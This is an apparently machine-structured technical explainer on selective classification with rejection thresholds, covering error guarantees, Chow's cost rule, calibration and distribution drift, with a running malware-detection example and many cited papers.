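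Kalan and colleagues train a separate decision function for each class instead of setting a threshold on an existing score. On 19,020 simulated telescope events with error limits of 5%, their better version rejected 43% of the test cases, while an earlier method from 2014 rejected 60%. The average errors were 4.2% and 4.9%. On a medical dataset of only 310 patients, one of the two averages was 5.4%. The theory allows for this excess because it guarantees each limit only to within a margin, which shrinks with the square root of the number of labelled cases in that class.

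The rarer class determines how many labels the operator needs. Under the binomial bound, certifying that a fixed rule misses at most 5% of malware requires testing it on 59 malicious apps without a miss. If a tenth of the stream is malicious, the operator has to label about 590 randomly chosen apps to find that many. A limit of 1% would require 299 malicious apps and about 3,000 labels.

### Thresholds for automatic labelling

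The same thresholds help to build datasets cheaply. In selective auto-labelling, an AI model labels a large batch, the operator accepts the labels the model is confident about, and people label the rest. This setting suits the statistics because the whole batch exists from the start. The operator can draw the calibration sample from it at random, so the sample and the batch come from the same distribution.

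For each new label, Huang and colleagues compute the share of known mistakes in the calibration sample that have a lower uncertainty score. If this share is 2%, only about 2% of the model's mistakes should have a score that low. Multiplying the share by the estimated number of mistakes in the batch gives the number of mistakes to expect among the accepted labels if the threshold is set at that label's score. The method accepts the largest set of labels for which the expected number of mistakes, divided by the number of accepted labels, is at most the target error rate.

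With 1,000 calibration labels and a target of 10%, Huang and colleagues' method accepted 65% of ImageNet photographs for one network, with an error of 9.8%. SGR, with a failure probability of 20%, accepted 58% with an error of 7.5%. Part of the difference comes from what each method guarantees. SGR keeps a margin so that most single calibrations meet the target, while Huang and colleagues control the average error over repeated calibrations. When they repeated their method 1,000 times on multiple-choice exam questions, the error exceeded 10% in 48% of the runs. In nine runs out of ten, the error was at most 11.4% with 1,000 calibration labels, 13.9% with 100 and 21.4% with 10.

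Huang and colleagues report that SGR accepted about 1% of cases on some mathematics and programming tasks with only 100 to 300 calibration labels. In one instance, 11% of the accepted cases were wrong, against a target of 5%. About three accepted calibration cases are too few for any bound to certify a 5% error rate. Huang and colleagues therefore seem to have kept a very strict threshold after every test had failed, so their result is weak evidence against SGR's guarantee.

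*Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) controls the error rate of the finished dataset, in which experts have labelled the doubtful cases. In the running example, the 70 mistakes are 1.4% of all 5,000 cases and 1.5% of the accepted cases. The error rate of the finished dataset never rises as the threshold tightens, because each additional expert label removes a mistake or changes nothing. The method can therefore check every threshold at the full failure probability, without correcting for the number of thresholds checked.

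The gap between the two measures grows as coverage falls. Huang and colleagues ran this method on ImageNet with a target of 5%, using a weaker model that was wrong on 40% of the images. They found that 12.9% of the accepted AI labels were wrong. That may be acceptable to someone training a model on the complete dataset. But if each accepted label leads to a separate decision, such as releasing an app from quarantine, the accepted-set error is the relevant figure.

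### What the guarantee covers

Like the coverage guarantee, SGR's guarantee assumes that calibration cases and future cases are independent draws from one distribution. The long-run error rate among accepted future cases is then at most the computed bound, with the stated probability. If that probability is 95% and many operators each drew their own sample and ran the procedure, at most 5% of them would have a true error rate above their bound.

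Near-copies of the same malware violate independence here too, because the classifier will probably get all of them right or all of them wrong. Balaji had a similar difficulty with multiple solutions to the same mathematics problem, and used only one solution per problem in each calibration. An operator could likewise keep one app per group of near-copies, but the guarantee would then apply to groups rather than individual apps.

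The stated probability also counts calibrations that produce no threshold as successes, since a system that accepts nothing makes no mistakes. In one of Balaji's simulations, only 0.4% of calibrations produced a threshold, and 69% of those thresholds had a true error above the target. The overall failure rate was still far below the permitted 10%. The excess error was typically small, at 4% to 12% of the target, which for a 10% target means a true error of 10.4% to 11.2%. Even so, an operator who repeats the calibration on small samples until one produces a threshold should not rely on the stated probability.

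A single month can exceed the target even if the guarantee holds. With a true error of 1.5% and 4,600 accepted cases a month, the expected number of silent errors is 69, with a standard deviation of 8. The monthly error would fall between about 1.1% and 1.9% in 19 months out of 20, and would exceed 1.5% in nearly half of all months.

If the data drift, the guarantee no longer applies. Balaji calibrated thresholds on one set of problems and applied them to others. The error exceeded the target in 40 of 45 comparisons where the new problems were harder for the model, and in none of the 27 where they were easier. Some methods keep a guarantee under limited kinds of drift, but only with further assumptions about how the data change.

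## Can one threshold meet both the budget and the error target?

One threshold can meet both targets only if some point on the risk-coverage curve has at least the coverage the budget requires and at most the error the target allows. Each threshold selects a single point on the curve, so it fixes coverage and accepted-set error together.

In the running example, a quota of 400 rejections a month leaves an error rate of 1.5% among the accepted cases, while a target of 1% requires 1,000 rejections, so no threshold satisfies both. A target of 2% requires only about 321 rejections, so any threshold that produces between 321 and 400 meets both the quota and the target. No threshold can meet a target of 0.9%, because the error rate is 1% throughout the high-confidence band.

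These figures assume that the operator knows the curve. Certifying an error target from labels requires a safety margin, which makes the conflict with the budget worse. For the 1.5% target, the margin raised the number of rejections from 400 to about 850.

*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) points out that when the score ranks predictions poorly, the thresholds that meet an error limit can form separate intervals. The operator should therefore check every coverage level that the budget allows, not just the lowest.

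### Capping one quantity or pricing both

When the targets conflict, the operator can cap the workload and minimise the error, cap the error and minimise the workload, or minimise a weighted sum of the two. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the two caps with a bank that scores loan applications. If the number of loan officers is fixed, the bank can choose the coverage that leaves them as many difficult applications as they can handle. If it can hire, it can cap the error instead and use the resulting coverage to work out how many officers it needs.

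A strict error cap can require a lot of reviewing. Pugnana and colleagues applied SGR to 16 selective classification methods, with a failure probability of 0.1%. When the target error rate was a tenth of the rate from always guessing the most common class, the best method accepted an average of 56% of cases across the 44 datasets.

Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that all three approaches lead to the same kind of rule, which is to reject the cases with the highest probability of error. To see why, suppose a system accepts a case with a 20% chance of error and rejects one with a 10% chance. Swapping the two leaves the workload unchanged and lowers the expected number of mistakes. The approaches differ only in where they put the cut-off.

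That cut-off is usually higher than the error target, because the target limits the average error across accepted cases. In the running example, the operator can accept the middle band, where each prediction has a 5% chance of being wrong, and still average 1.5% error. Rejecting every case with more than a 1.5% chance of error would send reviewers 600 extra cases.

The rule also assumes that every review takes equally long. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) suggests capping reviewer hours instead of cases if capacity is measured in hours. Ranking cases by probability of error alone is then no longer best, because reviewing cases that have a 10% chance of error and take ten minutes each prevents more mistakes per hour than reviewing cases that have a 30% chance and take ninety.

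### Chow's rule

Pricing both quantities gives the rule that Chow published in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Let $c$ be the cost of a review, $L$ the cost of an accepted mistake, and $p$ the probability that a prediction is wrong. Accepting the prediction costs $pL$ on average and rejecting it costs $c$, so rejection is cheaper when

$$pL > c, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{c}{L}.$$

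At the earlier cost ratio of 1 to 10, only the low-confidence band goes to reviewers. If a review costs a fiftieth as much as a mistake, the cut-off is 2%, and the middle band goes too. The total monthly costs, with one review as the unit, confirm this:

| Bands sent to reviewers | Reviews | Silent errors | Total cost at 1 to 10 | Total cost at 1 to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 190 | 1,900 | 9,500 |
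| Low | 400 | 70 | **1,100** | 3,900 |
| Low and middle | 1,000 | 40 | 1,400 | **3,000** |
| All | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

Geifman and El-Yaniv objected that such costs are often unknown, but a target implies a figure even if nobody states it. Rejecting 400 cases minimizes the total cost when a mistake costs between about 3 and 20 times as much as a review, and rejecting 1,000 does so when it costs between 20 and 100 times as much. An operator who insists on the 1% target is therefore accepting 20 extra reviews for each mistake prevented. At 72 minutes a review, the extra 600 reviews would occupy four and a half analysts and prevent 30 mistakes a month, which is 24 hours of work per mistake. An operator may find it easier to judge whether preventing a mistake is worth 24 hours of work than to name a cost from scratch.

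The derivation assumes that reviewers are always right, as does *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026). If reviewers get a share $q$ of cases wrong, a rejected case costs $c + qL$ on average, and the cut-off rises to $c/L + q$. If $c/L$ is 1/50 and reviewers are wrong 4% of the time, the cut-off is 6%, so the middle band is no longer worth reviewing.

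Some mistakes can also be worse than others. If missing a malicious app is as bad as having to do 50 reviews, and blocking a harmless one is as bad as having to do 10, the system should reject a "benign" prediction when its chance of error exceeds 2% and a "malware" prediction when it exceeds 10%.

Unlike the quantile rule, Chow's rule needs scores that are accurate probabilities. Suppose an overconfident model estimates a 1.5% chance of error for the middle band when the true chance is 5%. At a cost ratio of 1 to 50, the rule then wrongly accepts the whole band. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

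### What moves the whole curve

None of these choices removes the conflict. The operator needs a better curve to meet both targets. With a perfect ranking, a quota of 400 would be more than enough to catch every mistake.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, study how far a real selective classifier falls short of this ideal. For a classifier with accuracy $a$ without rejection, a perfect ranking gives an accuracy of 1 at any coverage $c$ up to $a$, and $a/c$ above that. The gap $\Delta(c)$ is this ideal accuracy minus the real accuracy at the same coverage. In the running example, the gap is 1.5 percentage points at 92% coverage and zero at full coverage.

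Rabanser and Papernot bound the gap measured on a test set by a sum of five terms:

$$\hat\Delta(c) \le \varepsilon_{\text{Bayes}} + \varepsilon_{\text{approx}} + \varepsilon_{\text{rank}} + \varepsilon_{\text{stat}} + \varepsilon_{\text{misc}}.$$

- **Bayes noise** is error that no classifier could avoid with the same inputs, for example when a malicious app and a harmless one have identical features.
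- **Approximation error** is the extra error of a model that falls short of the best possible classifier.
- **Ranking error** is the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong cases. It compares the accepted set with an equally large set of the cases that the model is most likely to get right.
- **Statistical noise** comes from using a finite test sample, and shrinks with the square root of its size.
- **The remaining term** covers incomplete training and drift.

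The sum is an upper bound and its terms can interact, so it is more useful as a list of causes than as an exact breakdown. A larger model, for instance, often reduces both approximation error and ranking error.

A more accurate model that made about a third fewer mistakes in the high and middle bands would cut the 70 silent errors to 46, and 400 rejections would then meet the 1% target. Rabanser and Papernot compared two sizes of Google's Gemma 3 language model on multiple-choice questions. On a broad exam benchmark, the smaller model was 59.6% accurate and the larger one 74.5%, and the gap averaged over all coverage levels fell from 0.107 to 0.082. The gap varied more with question difficulty than with model size. For the smaller model, it averaged 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the noisiest.

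**A better error ranking.** Suppose all 40 mistakes in the high-confidence band come from one malware family of 50 apps. A new score ranks these 50 apps as doubtful, so they are rejected in place of 50 typical low-confidence cases, 15 of which are wrong. The accepted set then contains 70 − 40 + 15 = 45 mistakes, or just under 1%. Both targets are now met, although the classifier still makes the same 190 mistakes.

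*Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025) shows that the best such score compares how common cases like the new one are among the classifier's correct predictions with how common they are among its wrong ones. Heng and Soh approximate this by measuring whether a case lies closer to training examples that the classifier got right or to those it got wrong. Their score could catch the malware family above, but only if the training data contain similar mistakes.

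The choice of score can change the workload considerably. *ShiftGuard* (2026) compared several scores for an image classifier that was wrong on 708 of 10,000 test images. With an error target of 5%, a score based on entropy, which measures how evenly the class probabilities are spread, left about 1,500 images for review, while a score based only on distance from known examples left about 3,800. The gap between scores also depends on coverage. Among the 5,000 most trusted predictions, a score that combined three signals let through 34 errors, compared with 8 for entropy. At 90% coverage the two were almost equal, with 286 and 281 errors. An operator should therefore compare scores at the coverage the system will use.

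Once a score is reasonably good, it is harder to improve. In the benchmark by Pugnana and colleagues, averaging the class probabilities of several networks ranked first, but 8 to 14 of the 18 methods were statistically indistinguishable from the best.

### Why rescaling the confidence does not repair the ranking

Neural networks are often overconfident. A common remedy, called calibration (a different use of the word from the calibration phase), is to rescale their confidence so that predictions with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. This makes Chow's rule usable but usually doesn't change the risk-coverage curve.

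Suppose a wrong prediction has a confidence of 99% and a right one has 90%. A strictly increasing transformation might change these to 80% and 60%, but any threshold that rejects the wrong prediction still rejects the right one. The transformation keeps every pair of predictions in the same order, so it changes the threshold's value but not which sets of predictions a threshold can accept.

*Safety-Flag* (2026) tested language models as content moderators and found that calibration improved their probabilities but did not change their risk-coverage curves. Sending the least confident items to reviewers reduced the error among the remaining items from 17.3% to 8.4% for Gemma-2-9B but left it at 24.7% for OLMo-2-7B. The size of the reduction depended on how well each model ranked its errors.

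Temperature scaling, the most widely used calibration method, divides a network's raw outputs by a constant before converting them to probabilities. With two classes this preserves the order of the cases, but with three or more it can reverse some pairs. Rabanser and Papernot give an example in which two cases have confidences of 57.6% and 51.2% before scaling, and 41.1% and 42.8% after. They find that such reversals are rare and bring only small improvements.

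The other exception is rounding. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) examined language models whose confidences were mostly above 99%, so many became identical when stored to four decimal places. Temperature scaling spread them out. For GPT-4o-mini, this raised coverage at a 5% error limit from at most 5% to between 63% and 75%, though it would not have raised coverage if the scores had been unrounded.

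### How rejection can raise accuracy and lower F1

Because a low accepted-set error can hide poor detection of the rarer class, malware researchers often report F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are real malware) and recall (the share of malware that the detector finds). With $TP$ detected malicious apps, $FP$ false alarms and $FN$ missed malicious apps,

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}.$$

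Harmless apps that the detector correctly passes do not appear in the formula. Suppose 500 of the 5,000 apps in the running example are malware, and most of the 400 rejected cases are correct detections:

| | All cases | Rejected | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware detected | 355 | 260 | 95 |
| Malware missed | 145 | 75 | 70 |
| False alarms | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| Harmless apps passed | 4,455 | 20 | 4,435 |
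| **Accuracy** | 96.2% | 70.0% | 98.5% |
| **F1** | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.73 |

Rejection removes 63% of the mistakes but 73% of the correct detections. F1 falls whenever rejection removes a larger share of the correct detections than of the mistakes. Accuracy still rises, because the 4,435 harmless apps make up most of the accepted set. Herzog and colleagues found that F1 fell in this way for most of the detectors they tested.

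A score can have this effect if it gives the rarer class lower confidence, even when the predictions are right. Pugnana and colleagues examined seven datasets in which the rarer class made up at most a quarter of the cases. At 70% coverage, 11 of the 18 methods cut the rarer class's share of the accepted set to less than half its original share. Two methods designed for unbalanced classes kept it almost constant. In *A Flexible and Adaptive Framework for Abstention under Class Imbalance* (2018), Shrikumar, Alexandari and Kundaje also warn that rejection rules aimed at accuracy can do badly on other measures, and they derive separate rules for several of them.

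F1 on the accepted set can fall without the whole system getting worse. If reviewers decide all 400 rejected cases correctly, they and the detector together find 430 of the 500 malicious apps with no false alarms, for an F1 of 0.92. However, 260 of the 400 reviews only confirm malware that the detector had already found.

An operator who cares about the rarer class can set the target on precision or recall instead, but the result then depends heavily on the labels. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026) used a model to extract facts from police crash reports, such as whether an animal was involved, and calculated how many flagged reports people would have to check to reach 90% precision. They would have to check almost all of them for eight of the nine variables when precision was measured against the incomplete database entries. The workload was lower for all nine when precision was measured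 against labels that people made for the study.

### Only one of the two failures is visible

The operator notices a missed budget immediately because the queue grows, but can detect a missed error target only from labels for accepted cases. If silent errors rise from 70 to 300 a month, the error rate among accepted cases rises from 1.5% to 6.5%, but the queue can stay the same length.

Chow's paper shows that the error rate follows from how the rejection rate changes with the threshold, so it can be estimated without labels if the model's probabilities are correct. The operator adds up the chances of error in the accepted set, which in the running example gives 4,000 × 1% + 600 × 5% = 70 mistakes. If drift makes the model wrong more often at the same confidence, the sum stays at 70 while the actual number of mistakes rises. Herzog and colleagues note that the model's own confidence is the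 only signal available after release.

Operators are more likely to notice and correct an overfull review queue than a missed error target. If 700 cases are rejected and they have time to review only 400, they can loosen the threshold until the queue fits. If the 300 cases they now accept are wrong as often as those in the low-confidence band were, this adds 90 undetected errors a month.

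## What happens to the accepted and rejected sets when the threshold stays put?

With a fixed threshold, the incoming data determine both the reviewers' workload and the number of silent errors. One can rise while the other falls, because the workload depends on the rejected items and silent errors occur only among the accepted ones.

### Workload and error at a fixed threshold

In month $m$, let $N_m$ be the number of arrivals, $p_m(u)$ the share of them with uncertainty score $u$, and $e_m(u)$ the error rate among cases with that score. With the threshold at $t$,

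$$\text{rejections}_m = N_m \sum_{u>t} p_m(u), \qquad \text{accepted-set error}_m = \frac{\sum_{u\le t} p_m(u)\,e_m(u)}{\sum_{u\le t} p_m(u)}.$$

Liang and colleagues likewise define coverage and selective risk under drift as averages over the new distribution, not the one used for calibration.

The formula for rejections does not include the error rates $e_m(u)$, so the classifier can become less accurate at every score without sending reviewers more cases. The error formula covers only cases with scores up to $t$, and reviewers never see those cases.

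The table below applies both formulas to the running example, with the threshold fixed between the middle and low-confidence bands. The error rate stays at 5% in the middle band and 30% in the low-confidence band.

| Month | Arrivals | High / middle / low band | Error in high band | Rejections | Mistakes that reviewers find | Silent errors | Accepted-set error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 5,000 | 80 / 12 / 8% | 1% | 400 | 120 | 70 | 1.5% |
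| Fewer arrivals | 1,700 | 80 / 12 / 8% | 1% | 136 | 41 | 24 | 1.5% |
| More doubtful cases | 5,000 | 60 / 20 / 20% | 1% | 1,000 | 300 | 80 | 2.0% |
| More confident mistakes | 5,000 | 80 / 12 / 8% | 5% | 400 | 120 | 230 | 5.0% |
| New cases that look ordinary | 5,000 | 90 / 6 / 4% | 4% | 200 | 60 | 195 | 4.1% |

**Fewer arrivals.** The workload falls with the arrivals, but the accepted-set error does not change, because the mix of cases is the same.

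When drift brings more doubtful cases, the threshold still works largely as intended. The classifier makes 380 mistakes instead of 190, but 300 of them go to reviewers. The middle band now makes up a quarter of the accepted set instead of an eighth, which raises the accepted-set error, but only to 2.0%. The extra work falls on the reviewers, who have time for only 400 of the 1,000 rejected cases.

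If the model starts making more mistakes with high confidence, reviewers may still receive 400 cases and find 120 mistakes, as they did during calibration, even though the number of errors among the accepted predictions has more than tripled.

When drift brings new cases that look ordinary, the annotation workload halves, but the classifier makes 255 mistakes instead of 190. More than three quarters of the 255 are in the accepted set, so nobody reviews them. An operator could easily mistake the smaller workload for an improvement in the classifier.

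A steady or falling workload is therefore no evidence of a steady error rate. The month with 1,000 rejections has the longest review queue, but its accepted-set error is less than half that of the two months with more confident errors. The reviewers' findings don't reveal this difference either, because 30% of the rejected predictions are wrong in every row. In *Calibrated Selective Classification*, Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022) make the related point about monitoring inputs that a shift in them is neither necessary nor sufficient for a change in accuracy.

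The guarantees from the calibration phase fail in different months. When fewer cases arrive, the guaranteed coverage and error rate still hold, and only the rejection quota is missed. When there are more doubtful cases, coverage drops to 80%, below a guarantee of 92%. In the last two rows, coverage is at least 92%, but the error rate is far above a 2% limit. Methods that maintain a guarantee under drift differ in which part of the data they assume stays the same.

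### Reweighting when only the inputs change

Confident mistakes can become more common when the mix of cases changes, even if no individual case becomes harder. Suppose again that the 40 mistakes in the high-confidence band all come from one malware family of 50 apps. The family grows to 250 apps a month and the other apps in the band fall from 3,950 to 3,750, but no app's label or score changes. The classifier still gets four in five of the family wrong, so it now makes 200 mistakes among 4,000 cases, and the error rate in the band rises from 1% to 5%.

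The old labelled cases are still informative in this situation, but they are in the wrong proportions. Reweighting corrects the proportions by giving each calibration case the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)},$$

where $p(x)$ is the frequency of such inputs in the calibration data and $q(x)$ their frequency now. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) credits the approach to a paper by Shimodaira from 2000. The estimated error among the accepted cases becomes

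$$\hat{E}(t) = \frac{\sum_{i:\,u_i \le t} w(x_i)\,\mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i \ne y_i]}{\sum_{i:\,u_i \le t} w(x_i)}.$$

Suppose 10,000 labelled calibration cases, in the original proportions, include 100 apps from the family, of which 80 are wrongly classified, 7,900 other high-confidence apps with no mistakes, and 1,200 middle-band apps with 60 mistakes. The family has become five times as common, so its apps get a weight of 5. The other high-confidence apps get 0.95 and the middle band gets 1. The weighted count is 80 × 5 + 60 = 460 mistakes among about 9,200 accepted cases. The correct error rate is therefore 5.0%, compared with 1.5% without the weights.

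The weights must distinguish the family from the other apps. If the operator compared only the old and new score distributions, every weight would be 1, because the two are the same, and the estimate would stay at 1.5%.

A correct estimate doesn't guarantee a usable threshold. If the family's scores are spread evenly through the high-confidence band, the error there is 5% at every threshold, so tightening the threshold cannot bring it back to 1.5%.

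**Large weights make the estimate less precise.** In the example, the estimate depends mainly on 80 mistakes, each counted five times. Its standard error is about 0.5 percentage points, roughly twice that of a labelled sample of the same size from the new month. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* warns of this instability in finite samples. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) derives a bound for reweighted calibration in which the margin for sampling error grows in proportion to the largest weight.

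**The operator has to estimate the weights.** *CORA* (2026), a safeguard for AI agents that operate phone apps, estimates each app's weight by dividing its share of a recent unlabelled sample by its share of the calibration set, then capping the result. When it chooses the threshold, it also adds one imaginary case with the largest weight and the worst outcome, as a safety margin. The cap makes the estimate more stable but can bias it. With a cap of 3, the malware example would give an error of 3.3% instead of 5.0%. *CORA* uses reweighting as an extra precaution and does not claim that it restores the exact guarantee.

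**The calibration data must include the new kinds of case.** If the 10,000 labelled apps included none from the family, there would be no examples of it to reweight.

### Promising an error limit and a coverage level together

With reweighting, an operator could in principle promise both a maximum error rate and a minimum coverage on the new data. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) study what such a promise requires when only the inputs change. Unlabelled new cases are enough to check the coverage, but checking the error also takes the old labels and the weights. Their procedure tests a list of thresholds fixed in advance and either certifies one that meets both limits or refuses to certify any.

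The closer the promised coverage is to the highest coverage that the error limit allows, the more cases the operator needs. Near that maximum, halving the gap roughly quadruples both the number of labelled old cases and the number of unlabelled new cases required.

These results hold if the operator knows the weights exactly. Liu and colleagues prove that more data cannot solve the problem if the operator knows only an upper limit on the weights. Any procedure that rarely issues a false certificate will, in some situations, be unable to reliably certify the two promises even though both could be met comfortably. The proof uses easy targets of 50% error and 50% coverage.

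As a compromise, the operator can divide the inputs into groups beforehand, assume that all cases within a group have the same weight, as they did in the malware family, and estimate one weight per group. In simulations of 1,024 settings, Liu and colleagues certified a threshold in 583 when they knew the weights, but in only 8 when they had to estimate them. Neither version violated its guarantee. A simpler plug-in rule, which had no such guarantee, clearly exceeded the limits in 662 settings. When they moved a question-answering system from one standard dataset to another, their procedure did not certify any threshold. Reweighting with enough margin to cover uncertainty in the weights may therefore leave the operator with no certified threshold.

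### Separate limits when only the class proportions change

A different guarantee still holds if malware becomes more or less common but the malicious and harmless apps themselves stay the same. In the earlier case, the system decided on 380 malicious apps and missed 70 of them, or 18%. It rejected the other 120 malicious apps, which went to reviewers along with 280 harmless ones, and it raised no false alarms.

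If 1,000 of the 5,000 apps are now malicious and each class behaves as before, the system decides 760 of the malicious apps and misses 140 of those, which is still 18%. The accepted-set error rises from 1.5% to 3.1%, and the number of rejections rises from 400 to about 489. The error within each class is stable because it does not depend on the size of the class.

Rava and Gang (2026) give a way to limit these errors in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*. "Neyman-Pearson" refers to the statistical tradition of limiting each type of error separately, and an indecision is a rejection. Their system puts two cut-offs on a single score and rejects the cases in between, as in the earlier example with a separate limit for each class. But it measures the error for a class only among the cases that received a decision, whereas Kalan and colleagues also counted the rejected cases.

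To choose the cut-offs, the operator takes labelled calibration cases that were not used to train the score and proceeds as follows:

1. For every possible pair of cut-offs, count the right and wrong decisions in each class.
2. Keep the pairs for which the counts are strong enough evidence that both errors are within their limits.
3. Among these, take the highest lower cut-off and the lowest upper cut-off, so that the system decides as many cases as possible. If the two cross, use a single cut-off and decide every case.

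Searching so many pairs would normally require a correction for the number of attempts. Rava and Gang avoid it by comparing all the pairs within a class with a single random process. They can compute exactly the chance that this process ever crosses the critical level. If it does not, no pair that breaks the class's limit can pass. Both limits then hold together with a stated probability, for example 95%.

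None of these steps uses the class proportions, so the guarantee covers any future mix of the two classes. It also limits the overall accepted-set error. Let $\pi_i$ be the share of class $i$ in the new data, $q_i$ the share of that class that the system decides, and $R_i$ the error among those decisions. Then

$$\text{accepted-set error} = \frac{\pi_1 q_1 R_1 + \pi_2 q_2 R_2}{\pi_1 q_1 + \pi_2 q_2}.$$

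The accepted-set error is a weighted average of $R_1$ and $R_2$, so it cannot exceed the larger of them. If both limits are 2%, the error stays at or below 2% whatever the proportions $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$. Coverage is $\pi_1 q_1 + \pi_2 q_2$, which changes with the proportions, so the operator can guarantee the error limit but not the quota.

Strict limits on two error rates can leave many cases undecided. Rava and Gang tested the method on records of 6,172 people from Broward County, Florida, predicting who would reoffend within two years. They used 4,000 records for calibration and repeated the test with 1,000 random splits. With both limits at 30%, the method left 36% of cases undecided on average. At 25% it left 64% undecided, compared with 79% for a version of Learn-then-Test, and at 20% it left about 96% undecided. In the simulations, the new method exceeded a limit in at most 0.54%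 of repetitions, although 5% was allowed. A rule that matched the observed errors to the limits without a safety margin exceeded one in 36% to 77% of repetitions.

These tests did not change the class proportions, so only the proof supports that part of the guarantee. The proof requires the inputs within each class to keep the same distribution. This condition is hard to meet for malware, because the malicious class contains many families. If a family that the detector often misses grows from a tenth of all malware to a third, the error for the whole class rises, even if the total amount of malware stays the same.

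### PQ learning

PQ learning makes no assumption about how the inputs change. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues introduced it in *Beyond Perturbations* (2020) and named it after the old distribution $P$ and the new distribution $Q$. The learner receives labelled cases from $P$ and unlabelled cases from $Q$, and it produces a classifier together with a set of inputs on which to use it. It must meet two requirements:

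- It rejects at most a share $\varepsilon$ of cases from $P$.
- At most a share $\varepsilon$ of all cases from $Q$ are both accepted and wrong.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, looks for new cases that the old labels do not settle:

1. It trains a classifier on the old labelled cases.
2. It searches for a rival classifier of the same type that agrees with the first on all the old cases but disagrees on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the new cases still accepted.
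3. If it finds one, it rejects every input on which the two disagree and searches again. If it finds none, it stops.

Suppose 250 of the 5,000 apps belong to a new malware family, and the classifier labels them all benign with high confidence. A second classifier that labels them malware fits the old labels equally well, so Rejectron rejects them. It would also reject them if they were harmless, because the old labels aren't enough to determine which classifier is right.

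To prove that this works, suppose the correct labelling rule is one of the possible rivals. It agrees with all the old labels. If the classifier had accepted and mislabelled more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the new cases, the correct rule would disagree with it on those cases, and the search would have found a rival. So when the algorithm stops, it has accepted and mislabelled at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the batch. Each round rejects more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the new cases, so there are at most $1/\varepsilon$ rounds.

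The operator has to rerun this algorithm when the inputs change, rather than choosing a threshold once, and the algorithm needs a batch of new cases before it can accept or reject any. Using a batch lets it detect a suspicious cluster of cases that each look ordinary. Goldwasser and colleagues trained on handwritten lower-case letters and tested on a mixture of lower and upper case. A variant of the algorithm reached high accuracy on the letters it accepted, and most of those it rejected were capitals.

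**The guarantee does not limit the new workload.** The share of new cases rejected is at most the share of old cases rejected plus the total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$. This distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. If the old rejection rate is 8% and the distance is 0.5, up to 58% of the new cases, or 2,900 of 5,000, may go to reviewers.

**The accepted-set error can be much higher than $\varepsilon$.** Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, point out that a system can meet a limit on total error by accepting few but comparatively risky cases. If $\varepsilon$ is 1% and the system accepts 250 of 5,000 new cases, 50 of those 250, or 20%, can be wrong without exceeding the limit.

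**The general bounds need a lot of data.** They depend on the VC dimension $d$, which measures how flexible a type of classifier is. A linear classifier with nine features has $d$ = 10. With 10,000 old and 10,000 new cases and a 5% failure probability, the theorem allows errors on up to 57% of new cases and rejection of up to 29% of old ones. With a million of each, the figures are 6.8% and 3.4%. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for some types of classifier, no PQ learner can reduce the sum of the two rates faster than $\sqrt{d/n}$, so four times as many labels at best halve the sum.

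Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, get a better bound by pricing rejections, as Chow's rule does. Their method chooses which new cases to reject so as to minimise the worst possible total cost under any labelling rule that fits the old labels. If a mistake costs 1 and a rejection costs $c$, the expected cost per case is at most

$$c \cdot |P-Q|_{TV} + \frac{2d\log_2 3n}{n},$$

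where $|P-Q|_{TV}$ is the total variation distance. With $d$ = 10, 10,000 old and new cases, a distance of 0.1 and rejections that cost a tenth of a mistake, the bound is about 0.04. However, it limits only the combined cost, not the error rate or the workload separately.

**The computation can be intractable.** Rejectron has to find the classifier with the fewest errors on a set of examples, which is infeasible in the worst case even for simple types of classifier. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves that, without assumptions about the distributions, accepting or rejecting the whole new dataset at once is no easier than deciding on each example separately. An efficient algorithm for either task can be converted into one for the other, and both tasks are likely to be intractable even for linear classifiers.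 Efficient algorithms exist when the old data follow a known, regular distribution, such as a bell curve, but real malware features are unlikely to follow one.

### When the labels themselves change

PQ learning in its basic form assumes that the same rule labels old and new cases. It therefore covers confident mistakes that become more common because a family grows, but not those that appear because previously benign inputs are now malicious.

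Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, show how the guarantee weakens when labels change. Consider the single rule that has the lowest combined error on the old and new data, and let $\lambda_{\text{old}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{new}}$ be its error rates on each. Let $b$ be the lowest error that any rule of the same type achieves on the old data, and $\eta$ the share of old cases the system may reject. Apart from a small sampling term, the share of new cases that are accepted and wrong is at most

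$$\lambda_{\text{new}} + \frac{\lambda_{\text{old}} + b}{\eta}.$$

If all three error rates are 0.5% and the system may reject 8% of old cases, the bound is 0.5% + 1%/0.08 = 13%. A small disagreement about the labels therefore makes the guarantee much weaker. Better algorithms cannot remove this problem entirely. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the best rule is wrong on a share $\lambda$ of the old and new cases, errors and rejections cannot in general both be kept below the order of $\sqrt{\lambda}$. For $\lambda$ = 1%, the square root is 10%.

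### Why no method can promise low error under arbitrary drift

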